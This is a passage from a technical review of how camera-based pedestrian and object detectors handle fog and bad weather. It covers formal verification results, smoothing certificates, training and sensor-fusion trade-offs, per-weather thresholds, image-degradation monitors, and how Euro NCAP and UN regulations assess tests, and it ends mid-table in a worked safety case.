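The exact bound is clearly better and takes negligible extra time. But the changes are tiny compared with those in dense fog. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is usual, a brightness change of 0.008 is about two levels out of 255, and noise of 0.0008 is a fifth of a level, which is too small for an ordinary image file to record.

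A proof can fail even when the network works, because the coordinate limits may be too loose. Brightness is a single number, so splitting its range might extend these results with a moderate amount of computation. Cohen and colleagues also found that proofs were harder when the aircraft was far from the runway. With a brightness change of 0.002, they could guarantee an IoU of only 0.34 for one distant view.

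The runway detector is meant to feed a second network that finds the runway's corners, so the whole system is reliable only within the range where both networks are. Cohen and colleagues could prove every runway box stable for brightness changes up to 0.002, but earlier work on a corner-finding network had reached only 0.00005 at the same standard. Naively combining the two results gives the whole system a limit of 0.00005.

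Both of their networks output one box and no confidence score, so they have nothing to rank and no duplicates to remove. In a full detector, one box's score might lie between 0.60 and 0.70 and another's between 0.65 and 0.75, so either could rank first. Duplicate removal adds more cases. In the earlier example of two pedestrians side by side, a one-pixel shift of box B determined whether box C was kept. If the verifier can't locate B that precisely, the proof has to cover both outcomes, and ten such undecided deletions could produce 1,024 cases. Cohen and colleagues left duplicate removal and YOLO detectors to future work. A detector such as YOLO26, which can run without duplicate removal, should be easier to verify in this respect.

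### A small YOLO in the verification competition

Researchers compare their verifiers in an annual competition, which includes a simplified detector. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) describe it in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* as a modified YOLOv2 with a much smaller backbone. It takes a 52 by 52 colour picture, which has about 150 times fewer values than a 640 by 640 one. It proposes five boxes in each cell of a 13 by 13 grid, or 845 in total. A verifier must prove that, under every permitted change to the pixels, at least one box still predicts the same object with confidence above a set threshold.

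This is a useful guarantee against missed objects, but it applies to the network's raw output. It doesn't rule out false boxes or establish which boxes survive duplicate removal. It covers bounded changes to pixels, not fog or rain.

In 2025 the YOLO problem was in the competition's extended track, which was for benchmarks that fewer than half of the participants had voted to include in the main track. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the problem had moved to the main track by 2026. It had 72 instances with a combined time limit of six hours, an average of five minutes each.

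The verifier α,β-CROWN won both years. In 2026 it solved 3,164 of the main track's 3,373 instances and scored 2,344 of a possible 2,400 points. Each of the 24 benchmarks is worth at most 100 points, so it must have earned at least 44 on YOLO. But the best tool on a benchmark gets 100 points however few instances it solves, and a counterexample earns as many points as a proof. A tool can therefore score well and still leave many detections unproved.

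Verifiers can attempt larger inputs too. The extended track in 2026 included six instances of a Collins Aerospace network with about 1.2 million input values, roughly the size of a 640 by 640 colour picture. α,β-CROWN earned the maximum score on every benchmark in that track, so it must have solved at least one of the six. Small inputs can still be difficult. Researchers have trained classifiers of 32 by 32 colour pictures specifically to make proofs easier. The best had a proved accuracy of 66 per cent when every pixel value could change by up to two levels. With changes of up to eight levels, the best reached 35 per cent.

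A proof is also only as reliable as the software that produces it. NeuralSAT came fourth in 2026, but the organisers recorded 94 of its results as wrong or lacking a valid counterexample. In 2025 they found that the same counterexample could break a requirement on one computer and satisfy it on another, because the computers rounded numbers differently. A proof that a score stays just above 0.25 may therefore not hold on the computer in the car. The organisers hope eventually to require proofs that separate software can check.

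### Smoothing a detector that is too large to analyse

In 2020, Chiang and colleagues proposed median smoothing, a way around the size limit that uses only the detector's outputs. It adds random noise to many copies of a picture, runs the detector on each copy, and takes the median of each output, such as the position of a box's left edge. Before taking the medians, it puts the boxes in a consistent order so that each median is for the same box across copies.

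The guarantee comes from the known shape of the noise. Let σ be its standard deviation, and consider any other picture within a Euclidean distance ε of the original. The median output for that picture must lie between two percentiles of the outputs for the original:

Φ(−ε/σ) and Φ(ε/σ),

where Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution. If ε equals σ, these are the 16th and 84th percentiles. So if the left edge is at pixel 98 at the 16th percentile and pixel 104 at the 84th, the median for every picture within that distance lies between 98 and 104. Testers estimate the percentiles from a finite number of noisy copies, so the guarantee holds at a stated level of confidence rather than with certainty. It also applies only to the smoothed detector, which a car would have to run many times on every frame.

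Distance is the main obstacle to using this method for weather. Noise with a standard deviation σ of 64 brightness levels is already heavy, and setting ε equal to σ gives a guarantee only out to a distance of 64. Even the one-level mist considered earlier moves a 640 by 640 colour picture 1,108 levels, or 17 times as far. At that distance the two percentiles are practically 0 and 100, so the guarantee puts practically no limit on the detector's output.

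Smoothing can instead vary a physical quantity, such as camera movement, as Hu and colleagues did in 2022. A version for fog would run the detector at many random fog densities around the current one and take the median output. If those densities had a standard deviation of 0.1 on the intensity scale and the fog shifted by 0.05, the new median would lie between the 31st and 69th percentiles of the original outputs, however many pixels the fog had changed. On the road, though, the software would have to add realistic fog to each frame, at the right distances, and sometimes remove it.

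### From one picture to a road

Each proof for the runway pictures and the small YOLO covers only one picture and one mathematical description of how that picture can change, so testers still have to sample scenes.

Proof can make each sampled scene more informative. Suppose a verifier proves, for 300 randomly chosen scenes, that a detector finds the pedestrian at every fog intensity from 0 to 0.6. By the 3/n rule, testers could then say with 95 per cent confidence that at most about 1 per cent of such scenes contain a failure anywhere in that range. Running the detector at only four intensities per scene could not support that conclusion. If the verifier ran out of time on 30 of the 300 scenes, the testers would have to count those as possible failures, and the limit would rise to about 13 per cent. The conclusion would hold for real fog only as far as the fog formula describes it correctly.

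In *Generate and Verify Semantically Meaningful Formal Analysis of Neural Network Perception Systems*, Serrano, Sylla and Warren (2020) tried to cover many scenes in a single proof. They trained one network to generate the image a car's camera would see, given the car's distance from a lane marking and its angle to it. A second network used that image to estimate the distance. They joined the two networks and used a verifier to check whether the estimate would always be within 25 centimetres of the true distance. The joined network has only two inputs, so the verifier could search over distances and angles instead of pixels.

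The verifier checked 400 cells that together covered the range of distances and angles. It proved the estimate accurate throughout 55 per cent of them, found a counterexample in 14 per cent, and reached no answer in 32 per cent. The verification took 208 hours, although the pictures were only 16 by 16 pixels. In a second experiment, another input controlled the width of a gap in the lane marking. The verifier proved the estimate accurate throughout only 37 per cent of the cells, even with the permitted error doubled to 50 centimetres.

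A tester could add fog density as an input in the same way, and a counterexample would then be a readable combination of distance, angle and fog. But the proof covers only pictures that the first network can draw, so it doesn't apply to a half-hidden pedestrian or a reflection on a wet road if the network never draws them. Serrano and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee is relative to this network, so someone still has to compare its pictures with real photographs. The competition now includes similar problems, in which one network draws a vehicle at a given distance and another estimates that distance, with pictures of up to 64 by 64 pixels.

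Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) studied TaxiNet, a Boeing network that estimates an aircraft's position and heading relative to the centreline of a taxiway. Their method, described in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, does not analyse the network at all.

1. They divide the aircraft's possible positions and headings into 15 states and count, in labelled pictures, how often TaxiNet gives each answer in each state. They do this separately for bright and dark pictures.
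2. They combine these frequencies with a model of the steering and the aircraft's motion. This gives the probability of moving from any state to any other in one time step.
3. They multiply these probabilities over many steps to calculate the chance that the aircraft ends up more than 8 metres from the centreline or points more than 35 degrees away from it.

TaxiNet's heading estimates were right 91 per cent of the time in bright pictures and 54 per cent in dark ones. When the aircraft was on the centreline and pointing straight ahead, TaxiNet gave the correct answer in 499 dark pictures but wrongly estimated that the aircraft was at an angle in 621. The next table gives the highest chance of an error over two periods of 20 steps, if there is at least a 90 per cent chance that the aircraft starts straight and centred.

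| Lighting in the two periods | Highest chance of an error |
|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 3% |
| Bright, then dark | 32% |
| Dark, then bright | 37% |
| Dark, then dark | 55% |
| Bright and dark pictures pooled | 31% |

Pooling the pictures would have hidden how well the system works in good light and how badly it works in the dark. Watson and colleagues also derive a limit on the chance of an error when lighting changes in an unknown order. For suitable starting positions, that chance is at most 1 − (1 − 0.306)ᵏ over k periods. The limit is valid, but it reaches 84 per cent after five periods, so it is of little practical use for this system. They warn that the probabilities come from simplified models and should be taken with "a grain of salt".

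The approach works for networks of any size, and engineers could apply it to a detector by measuring how often it misses a pedestrian at each distance and fog density. However, those miss rates would come from sampled pictures, so the proof would hold for the real system only if the sampled rates were accurate. The approach also assumes that errors in successive steps are independent once the aircraft's state and the lighting are fixed. If a network errs in 10 per cent of steps, the probability of three errors in a row is 0.1 per cent under that assumption, but up to 10 per cent if errors come in runs, as is likely in steady fog.

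## Do better training, more frames or more sensors remove the problem?

Tests and proofs describe a detector but don't improve it. Engineers can also train the detector on bad-weather images, combine its output over several frames, add other sensors, change its score threshold, or add a monitor to the vehicle that detects when the camera's image quality has dropped. Each of these helps in some conditions but adds something new to test.

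### Training on bad weather

In the earlier fog tests on small drones, training on a mix of clear and foggy pictures raised mAP@50 at a β of 0.09 from 0.229 to 0.829. *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation* reports that this training also lowered mAP@50:95 in clear air by 9.1 per cent. Precision in clear air fell from 0.971 to 0.946 and recall from 0.919 to 0.896.

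Training on foggy pictures moved the collapse to thicker fog but made it only slightly less steep. The largest drop in mAP@50:95 over a step of 0.01 in β was 0.078, compared with 0.095 before. The training and test pictures were made with the same fog software at the same ten densities, so the gain in real fog could be much smaller.

Mohamed and Huang compared training on one fog density with training on several. They added fog to 270,000 driving images, once with a visibility of 150 metres in every image and once with a mixture of five visibilities from 50 to 300 metres. Detectors trained on the mixture did about as well at 150 metres as those trained only at 150 metres, and nearly always did better in clear air. This is mildly reassuring about untested densities, because it suggests that much of what a detector learns at one density carries over to others.

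Training on rendered fog brought only small gains in real fog. Mohamed and Huang took detectors trained on rendered fog and trained them further on real foggy pictures. They had only 1,140 real pictures, including those set aside for testing. With the usual settings, the detectors did worse than one that had never been trained on rendered fog. Raising the learning rate (the size of each training adjustment) tenfold turned this into a gain of at most 0.0117 mAP. Twenty-two volunteers found Mohamed and Huang's fog more realistic than an older method's in 93 per cent of comparisons, but the older fog was just as useful for training.

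Real pictures of bad weather are better training material. In *Bridging Clear and Adverse Driving Conditions*, Shapiro, Showgan and Mullick (2025) trained a detector on clear pictures from the ACDC collection plus real pictures of one other condition, and tested it on all the conditions. The table shows average precision in per cent. Scores can be compared only within a column, because the clear pictures contain more small objects.

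| Added to the clear pictures | Fog | Rain | Night | Snow | Clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 44.6 | 31.9 | 21.8 | 39.8 | 32.3 |
| Rain | 51.1 | 35.9 | 21.5 | 41.0 | 31.7 |
| Night | 46.2 | 32.4 | 24.5 | 37.4 | 32.0 |
| Snow | 51.4 | 34.2 | 21.8 | 44.5 | 31.9 |
| All four | 53.0 | 36.1 | 25.6 | 47.0 | 32.3 |

For rain, night and snow, the best single addition to the training data was images of the same condition. Training on fog, rain or snow left the night score at about 22, so a team can't rely on fog training to improve detection at night. For fog, however, images of rain or snow helped more than images of fog. The content of the images may explain this. In Mahin and colleagues' count of ACDC images, the snow set has about three times as many people and buses as the fog set, though the two sets are almost the same size.

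Shapiro and colleagues found that rendered weather was a poor substitute for real bad weather. Averaged over bad weather, training on their best artificial pictures gave 33.9, compared with 39.1 for real ones. Simple edits, such as tinting, blurring and drawing raindrops, reached 33.3, nearly as much as a pipeline built from a driving simulator and an image-generating network. They didn't report a detector trained on clear pictures alone, so their table doesn't show how much each addition gained. The best way to make artificial pictures isn't settled. *Scalable Evaluation of the Realism of Synthetic Environmental Augmentations in Images* (2026) cites an earlier comparison in which style transfer, which repaints a picture in the style of another, worked best on real bad weather.

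All these results are pooled scores, so they don't show whether training makes individual objects flip less often. The average can also rise while performance under one effect falls, as with Pettersen and Zhu's retrained cone detector, which got worse in snow.

### Filling gaps with earlier frames

A vehicle can use several frames instead of one. Tracking software keeps a record of each object, predicts where its box should be in the next frame, and looks for a new box that matches. If it finds none, it can report the predicted box for a while.

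The software in *ALBIREO* (Taherin, Cano and colleagues, 2026) mainly saves energy by running the detector less often. For each object it stores ten numbers: the position and size of the box, how fast these are changing, and the acceleration of the position. When the detector runs and misses an object that the tracker had confirmed, the software uses the predicted box instead, provided the last real detection scored at least 0.5. It does this at most twice in a row, and deletes the object if the detector misses it a third time in a row.

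On 200 dashcam clips, the detector YOLO26x had an AP@50 of 0.617 with the rescue rule and between 0.572 and 0.578 without it. This comparison overstates the rule's benefit, because the versions without it deleted an object after a single miss. YOLO26x running on every frame with no tracker scored 0.609, so the complete system's gain over the plain detector was 0.8 points, while skipping 19 per cent of frames. With two other detectors, YOLO11x and RF-DETR-Large, the complete system scored 0.5 to 1.2 points below the plain detector. Its predicted boxes were also less exact with all three detectors, lowering mAP@50:95 by about 4 to 5 points.

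Brief losses of objects are evidently still common in the detectors of 2026. In the clips, the software rescued at least one object in 61 per cent of the frames on which YOLO26x ran, and in 56 per cent for RF-DETR-Large. These are not miss rates, because a frame counts even if only one of many objects is missing, the frames are a fifth of a second apart, and some of the objects had probably gone behind something.

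How much a tracker helps depends on whether misses come singly or in runs, the same question that TaxiNet's errors raised. Say a detector misses a pedestrian in 10 per cent of frames and the tracker can fill two misses in a row, so the pedestrian disappears only at the third. If a miss follows a miss with probability r, the chance of missing three given frames is 0.1 × r², and the tracker fills a share 1 − r² of the missed frames. (At 30 frames a second, even independent misses open a gap about every 37 seconds.)

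| Chance that a miss follows a miss (r) | Chance of three misses in a row | Missed frames filled |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (independent) | 0.1% | 99% |
| 0.5 | 2.5% | 75% |
| 0.9 | 8.1% | 19% |
| 1 | 10% | 0% |

When sensor noise pushes a score back and forth across the threshold, r is low and the tracker works well. In steady fog, a pedestrian's score can stay at 0.20, below a threshold of 0.25. Then r is close to 1 and the tracker barely helps. Taherin and colleagues don't break their results down by weather, so they don't show where real fog falls in this table. Anyone with labelled foggy video could find out by counting how often one miss is followed by another.

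Lengthening the memory to allow five or eight rescues in a row lowered accuracy in trials because outdated boxes stayed in the output. Even two rescues at five frames a second cover 0.4 seconds, in which a car at 50 kilometres an hour travels 5.6 metres.

A moving car may cross a narrow band of failure in about two frames, so tracking is well suited to handling these bands, which sampled tests are most likely to miss. Tracking can't help with a pedestrian hidden by fog from the start, because the detector must find an object before the tracker can follow it. Combining frames also resembles the smoothing used for certificates, but it provides no guarantee.

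### Radar, lidar and thermal cameras

A second sensor is most useful if it fails at different times from the first. Lidar, which measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses, works in the dark because it supplies its own light. But fog weakens its pulses both on the way out and on the way back. At a visibility of 50 metres, 5 per cent of the light from a car 50 metres away reaches a camera, while the fog leaves 5 per cent of 5 per cent, or 0.25 per cent, of a lidar pulse after the round trip.

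Fog also reflects part of the pulse straight back. In the lidar model that Mohamed and Huang use, the sensor records whichever reflection is stronger. Once the fog's reflection is stronger than the car's, the measured point jumps from the car to a false position closer to the sensor, so lidar has sharp changes too.

Adding lidar to a camera doesn't necessarily prevent a large drop in performance in fog. *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation* cites an experiment by Mai and colleagues, who added simulated fog to the KITTI driving scenes and tested a detector that combined both sensors. Its score for moderately difficult objects fell by about 43 points. Training on clear and foggy scenes together recovered about 27 of those points but lowered the score in clear air by 8 per cent. The camera-only drone detector showed much the same trade-off.

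Thermal cameras work well at night because they record heat instead of visible light, but fog droplets absorb and scatter infrared too. The same drone paper describes the 36-hour closure of London's Gatwick Airport after drone sightings. Reports on the incident said that dense fog and light rain had made both the ordinary and the thermal cameras much less effective. This single incident shows that the same weather can impair both kinds of camera at once, but it doesn't measure the effect.

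Radar is the best complement to a camera in fog. Its waves are a few millimetres long, hundreds of times the width of a fog droplet, so they pass through almost undisturbed. Radar measures distance and speed well, but its picture is coarse, so it is much worse than a camera at telling a pedestrian from a signpost.

An example with invented figures shows why shared failures matter. Fog is present 10 per cent of the time, and a camera and a lidar each miss 5 per cent of pedestrians in clear air and 55 per cent in fog, which is 10 per cent overall. If fog is the only thing their failures have in common, both miss the same pedestrian 3.3 per cent of the time (0.9 × 0.05² + 0.1 × 0.55²), and 30 per cent of the time in fog. Multiplying the overall rates would wrongly give 1 per cent. A radar that misses 10 per cent of pedestrians in all weather is no better than the lidar on average, but using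 it in place of the lidar lowers the rate at which both sensors miss to 1 per cent overall and 5.5 per cent in fog.

The system must also decide what to do when its sensors disagree. If it brakes whenever either sensor reports an obstacle, it acts on the false alarms of both, but if it waits for both to agree, it fails to brake for any obstacle that either one misses. This problem is one of the main arguments for using cameras alone, as Tesla does. Supporters add that cameras are cheap, that they record the colours and markings that roads are designed around, and that people drive by sight.

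The last point is weaker in fog than in clear air. People can't see through dense fog either, and careful drivers slow down. A camera-only car would have to detect the fog and do the same, and the US investigation into Tesla's system is about crashes in which the system allegedly didn't detect the fog in time. Disagreement between sensors is also useful, because a strong radar echo where the camera shows an empty road is a good reason to slow down.

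### A separate threshold for each kind of weather

Bad weather mostly makes detectors miss real objects rather than report false ones. In *Beyond Clear Skies* (2026), rendered snow raised the share of missed drones by 15.8 percentage points and rendered fog by 12.7, while the proportion of false boxes hardly changed. An obvious response is to lower the score threshold in bad weather and accept more false alarms.

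*Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* uses conformal risk control to decide how far to lower it. The method needs n labelled pictures of one kind of weather. For a threshold τ, R(τ) is the share of objects that the detector misses in a picture, averaged over the n pictures. If users will accept an average share α, the method picks the highest τ for which

(n × R(τ) + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α.

The extra 1 accounts for the possibility that the detector misses everything in the next picture. With an α of 0.2 and 128 foggy pictures, R(τ) can be at most 0.194. With nine pictures the limit falls to 0.111, and with fewer than four no threshold qualifies.

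The detector is then guaranteed to miss, in expectation, at most 20 per cent of the objects in the next picture. This holds even for small n and however jagged the detector's response curve is, provided the next picture comes from the same mix of conditions as the labelled ones. The limit applies to the average over pictures, so the detector could miss a larger share of objects in the densest fog.

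The researchers tested separate thresholds for each condition with the detector YOLOv8x. On DAWN, a collection of real traffic pictures, these thresholds kept the average share of missed objects between 18.8 and 19.4 per cent in fog, rain, snow and sand, but produced 1.6 to 6.2 false alarms per picture. With a single threshold for all four, the detector missed 25.1 per cent in fog. On night pictures from BDD100K, it missed 28 to 36 per cent with a threshold chosen on clear days. Night thresholds brought this back to 20 per cent, but with 43 to 117 false alarms per picture, far too many for a car to brake for each one.

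Detectors miss some objects at any score threshold. Between 11 and 18 per cent of objects had no matching box even when the researchers kept every box with a score of at least 0.001. These objects alone account for most of the misses that a 20 per cent limit allows, and they make a 10 per cent limit impossible to meet.

Lowering the threshold delays a flip but does not remove it. In the earlier example, the pedestrian's score falls in a straight line as fog thickens, and lowering the threshold from 0.25 to 0.15 moves the flip from a fog intensity of 0.7 to 0.9.

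Weather-specific thresholds also add a new kind of flip. The system has to identify the weather, and the researchers' camera-based estimators couldn't reliably distinguish fog from other conditions. If the threshold is 0.25 for "rain" and 0.15 for "fog", every object that scores between these values appears or disappears when the estimate switches between the two, even if the image barely changes.

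The researchers also propose letting users set the trade-off between misses and false alarms directly. A user chooses λ, the number of false alarms worth accepting to avoid one miss. If a box has probability p of being a real object, keeping it adds 1 − p false alarms on average, and dropping it adds the equivalent of λp false alarms. Keeping it is therefore better when p is at least 1/(1 + λ), which is 9.1 per cent when λ is 10. In DAWN's fog pictures, 17 per cent of the boxes near this cut-off were real, so the software underestimated their probability and would discard some boxes worth keeping. When errors were weighted this way, separate thresholds for each kind of weather were no better than a single one. They are useful only if the aim is to limit misses in each kind of weather.

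### Recognising a degraded picture

A detector may return no boxes because the road is empty or because the camera can't see it. Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds*, built a monitor that measures how degraded the picture is instead of relying on the boxes. They attached a small network to several layers of a detector's backbone. They trained it to give similar outputs for different pictures with the same sequence of faults, such as blur followed by noise, and different outputs for pictures with different faults. The average output for clean pictures serves as a reference, and the monitor raises an alarm when a new picture's output is too far from it. The monitor adds 0.67 milliseconds to a YOLOv10-m detector's running time of 4.87 milliseconds.

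The measure of success was the chance that a degraded picture gets a higher alarm score than a clean one, where guessing would give 50 per cent. For mixed artificial faults, the figure rose from 89 per cent at the mildest of five levels to 97 per cent at the strongest. The results for real weather, from up to three collections of driving pictures, were lower.

| Real weather | Trained without weather effects | Trained with rendered weather |
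|---|---|---|
| Dense fog | 77–91% | 82–97% |
| Heavy snow | 69–85% | 72–95% |
| Heavy rain | 64–79% | 81–89% |
| Light rain | 60% | 78% |
| Light snow | 51% | 81% |

The monitor also has sharp boundaries. When Becker and colleagues darkened pictures in five steps, its figures were 49, 49, 50, 51 and 98 per cent, so it failed to detect the first four levels and was nearly perfect at the fifth. For one change in contrast, the figures rose and fell between levels, at 48, 60, 51, 84 and 57 per cent. Becker and colleagues point out that the numbered levels don't always represent a steady loss of information, so the scale may cause part of these jumps. Even so, a tester who checked the monitor only at the darkest level would have badly overestimated it.

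Making the monitor more sensitive catches more faulty pictures but also raises more false alarms. When Becker and colleagues allowed false alarms on 5 per cent of clean pictures, the monitor missed 26 per cent of the pictures with the mildest faults and 9 per cent of those with the strongest. When they set it to catch 95 per cent of the pictures with the mildest faults, it raised false alarms on 57 per cent of clean pictures.

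The monitor can raise an alarm when the detector has missed nothing, or stay silent when it has missed something. Across 120 combinations of fault and level, the faults that were easiest to recognise also tended to reduce detection most (a rank correlation of 0.85), but that is weak evidence about any single picture. Conditions are dangerous when the detector is already missing pedestrians and the monitor is still silent. Testers have to run both on the same pictures to find these conditions, and show that the alarm comes before the detector reaches its performance boundary.

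### Slowing down or handing over

Slowing down is effective in fog because the detector no longer has to find pedestrians from as far away. If a detector needs a fixed share of the light from a pedestrian to reach it, doubling the density of the fog halves the distance at which it can find the pedestrian, for example from 40 metres to 20. A car that reacts in half a second and brakes at 6 metres per second squared can stop within 40 metres when travelling at 69 kilometres an hour, and within 20 metres at 46. The slower car also has more frames in which to find the pedestrian.

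Handing control to the driver takes longer. If the driver needs ten seconds to take over, a car at 100 kilometres an hour travels 278 metres in that time. That is more than five times as far as the driver can see when fog cuts visibility to 50 metres. The car would have to start slowing down before the driver responds, and in patchy fog possibly before the monitor's first alarm.

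## What do safety standards and regulators ask of sampled tests?

The main standards and regulations for automated driving let the manufacturer choose how many fog densities to test and how far apart to space them, but the manufacturer must then argue that the tests were enough. Euro NCAP's *Crash Avoidance Frontal Collisions Protocol* (2026), which European testers use to rate automatic braking in new cars, sets an exact grid of tests, but the testers run them only in clear, dry air.

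### Hazards that nobody has found yet

ISO 21448 (2022) covers hazards that arise without a malfunction, because a function isn't good enough for the situation. If a detector misses low-contrast pedestrians, that is a functional insufficiency in the standard's terms, and the fog that exposes it is a triggering condition. Developers sort scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether they are known.

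In the earlier example, a detector finds a pedestrian at fog intensities of 0.2 and 0.6 but misses the same pedestrian at 0.4. If testers try only 0.2 and 0.6, the miss at 0.4 is an unknown hazardous scenario. Testing at 0.4 makes it known, and the developers can then retrain the detector or restrict where the car drives. Nobody can list the unknown scenarios, so developers must argue that the remaining risk from them is acceptably low. They set the target for that risk themselves, and if they use random tests to show they meet it, the 3/n rule gives the number of failure-free tests they need.

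ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) adds guidance for AI components in road vehicles. It covers safety requirements for the trained network, the management of its training and test data, and the argument that the network meets those requirements. For a detector used in fog, developers would have to explain which fog densities their data include and why those are adequate.

UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, is built around the safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The standard lists topics the argument must address and requires an independent assessment, but it doesn't prescribe a particular road test or pass mark. All three documents are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding.

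### Approving automated vehicles

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) governs the approval of fully automated vehicles in the European Union. It divides traffic scenarios into nominal, critical and failure scenarios, and includes principles for turning a range of conditions into specific tests. Critical scenarios include difficult weather, such as heavy rain or low sun shining into a camera. Authorities also assess the safety concept and audit how the manufacturer manages safety. According to *EU ADS Type Approval* (2026), an amendment this year added a route for approving automated valet parking and began to lift the production limit for that use.

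In June 2026 a United Nations forum approved the first global rules for automated driving systems, or ADS (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). One of the two texts, a draft regulation provisionally numbered 185, is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified member countries of it on 30 July 2026, and it will count as adopted after six months unless more than a fifth of them object.

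The rules apply from Level 3 upwards, where the system does all the driving within its stated conditions, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). So they don't cover ordinary automatic braking, or Tesla's FSD while a driver has to supervise it.

According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), a co-chair of the group that drafted the rules said the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in use than on strict tests with pass marks. Manufacturers must still test in simulation, on tracks and on public roads. Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* quotes a paragraph under which assessors check that the combined coverage of these tests "is sufficient to support the ADS safety case claims". Foretellix sells software for this kind of testing, so it has a commercial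 interest in the coverage requirement.

In April 2026 the European Commission proposed judging test coverage by operational environment, driving abilities, types of scenario and compliance with road rules. According to the proposal, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), no single item can robustly document coverage. None of these four criteria measures how closely tests are spaced within a range such as fog density, so a manufacturer might list fog as covered after testing one density.

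SAE, an engineering association, proposed a partial remedy in the same month. The proposal, described in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), would let assessors name scenarios missing from a manufacturer's tests and request evidence on them, or ask for variations of the tests already done. An assessor who saw that a detector passed at fog levels 0.2 and 0.6 could ask for a test at 0.4.

### Euro NCAP's grid

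Euro NCAP publishes safety ratings for car buyers and cannot keep a car off the road. The July 2026 version of its protocol tests the whole car, so the sensors, software and brakes must all work for the car to pass. In one scenario, an adult dummy moves into the car's path from the near side at 5 kilometres an hour. The table shows the conditions.

| Condition | Track tests |
|---|---|
| Car's speed | 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60 km/h |
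| Where the dummy would hit the car's front | 10, 25, 50, 75 and 90% of the way across |
| Light | Day, above 2,000 lux; night, with low-beam headlights |
| Sun | No driving towards or away from direct sunlight |
| Rain and snow | None falling, and a dry track |
| Visibility | More than 1 km |

Speed and point of impact form a grid of 30 cells by day and another 30 by night. The tests cover almost none of the fog axis. Meteorologists define fog as visibility below 1 kilometre, so these tests exclude it by definition. On the scale that Li and colleagues used, where an intensity of 1 means a visibility of 50 metres, a visibility of 1 kilometre is an intensity of 0.05.

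Testers run only a sample of the 60 cells. The manufacturer first predicts a result for each cell, from green (no collision) to red. Euro NCAP then draws three cells at random from the standard range and two from a harder extended range, leaving out any that the manufacturer marked red. It does this separately for day and night. If the manufacturer gave its standard-range predictions without simulation results, the car gets 67 per cent of the predicted score for that range when two of the three tests match the predictions, and nothing when only one does.

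The prediction is therefore used in place of results for the untested cells, and the random draw discourages manufacturers from exaggerating. The draw is less effective at finding isolated failures. If the standard range has 18 cells and the car fails in one that the manufacturer marked green, three tests have a 1 in 6 chance of including that cell.

The rules also allow a car to pass despite intermittent failures. If a car misses its predicted result in a test without added variation, the manufacturer can pay for two more runs, and the car passes if both succeed. A car that fails 30 per cent of runs in a cell, independently each time, would pass that cell about 85 per cent of the time (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.7²).

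### Variations the manufacturer can't prepare for

Euro NCAP also draws one variation at random for each scenario, from those the manufacturer says its car can handle. The dummy might walk 3 km/h faster or 2 km/h slower, start closer to the car's path, or face a slightly different way. A human driver might also take over from the steering robot before the critical moment.

*Integrating Robustness in Euro NCAP 2026 Crash Avoidance Assessment* (Palao, Schram and colleagues, 2026) explains that Euro NCAP introduced these changes because manufacturers could tune a system to a few fixed test points, and the car could then score well but do worse under small, realistic variations. The test in which a car ahead brakes used to have four cases and now has a grid of 77 cells.

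In trials with four vehicles, some systems that scored well braked much worse when a parked car or a few traffic cones were added. Small changes in the target's orientation could also have disproportionately large effects. These trials are good evidence that whole cars can respond sharply to small changes, but they varied the scenery, the target and the steering, not the weather.

The protocol has no track tests for rain, fog or sun glare. Manufacturers instead submit evidence from real driving, using Euro NCAP's *Field Data Template* (2026). For each type of road user, they supply at least three video clips of 3 to 5 seconds that show the system recognising it in adverse weather. The template groups rain, fog, dirt, ice and moisture in that category and doesn't require any clip to show fog. It has fields for the share of driving on wet or snowy roads, but none for visibility or rainfall.

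Manufacturers can also report a detection rate, but there is no pass mark, and they may withhold figures they consider commercially sensitive. Some loss of performance is acceptable as long as the function doesn't become fully unavailable. Because the manufacturer picks the clips, they show that the system can work in bad weather but not how often it fails.

This evidence has little effect on the score. The protocol divides each scenario's points for variations equally among the variations that apply, so adverse weather is worth about 0.75 of the 60 points for frontal collisions. Palao and colleagues want to move towards testing whole ranges of conditions from 2029, with light and weather added to those ranges.

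### A safety case for light fog

The UN rules rely on a safety case instead of a single performance measure, as Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes. A safety case divides a broad claim into smaller ones until each is supported by evidence an assessor can check. Here is a short safety case, with invented test results, for the claim that a detector finds pedestrians in light fog.

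1. **Claim.** In daylight fog with a visibility of 300 metres to 1 kilometre, the detector finds an unobstructed pedestrian in the car's path before the pedestrian is 25 metres away. It fails to do so in at most 1 of 1,000 encounters.
2. **Why 25 metres is enough.** The car drives at up to 50 kilometres an hour. If it reacts in half a second and brakes at 6 metres per second squared, it stops in 23 metres.
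3. **Test results.** The detector found the pedestrian in time in all of 400 encounters, 100 each at visibilities of 300, 400, 600 and 1,000 metres.
4. **Step from tested to untested conditions.** The detector will therefore do as well at the visibilities in between, on other streets and with other pedestrians.
5. **Link to real fog.** The fog in the tests affects the detector in the same way as fog on the road.
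6. **Limit of use.** If visibility drops below 300 metres, the car recognises this and slows down.

Step 3 does not justify the "therefore" in step 4. The 400 encounters were not a random sample, because the testers chose four visibilities. Even if they had been, the 3/n rule would only give an upper limit of 0.75 per cent on the failure rate, and the claim is 0.1 per cent. Step 4 needs its own evidence, and there are four main kinds that could support it.

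| Evidence for step 4 | What engineers would do | What would remain open |
|---|---|---|
| Smoothness measurement | Render each street at many closely spaced fog densities and show that each pedestrian's score changes little per step and stays well above the threshold | Other streets, and dips narrower than one step |
| Random sampling from the operational profile | Record about 3,000 independent encounters in light fog without a failure | Rare kinds of fog or street that the average hides |
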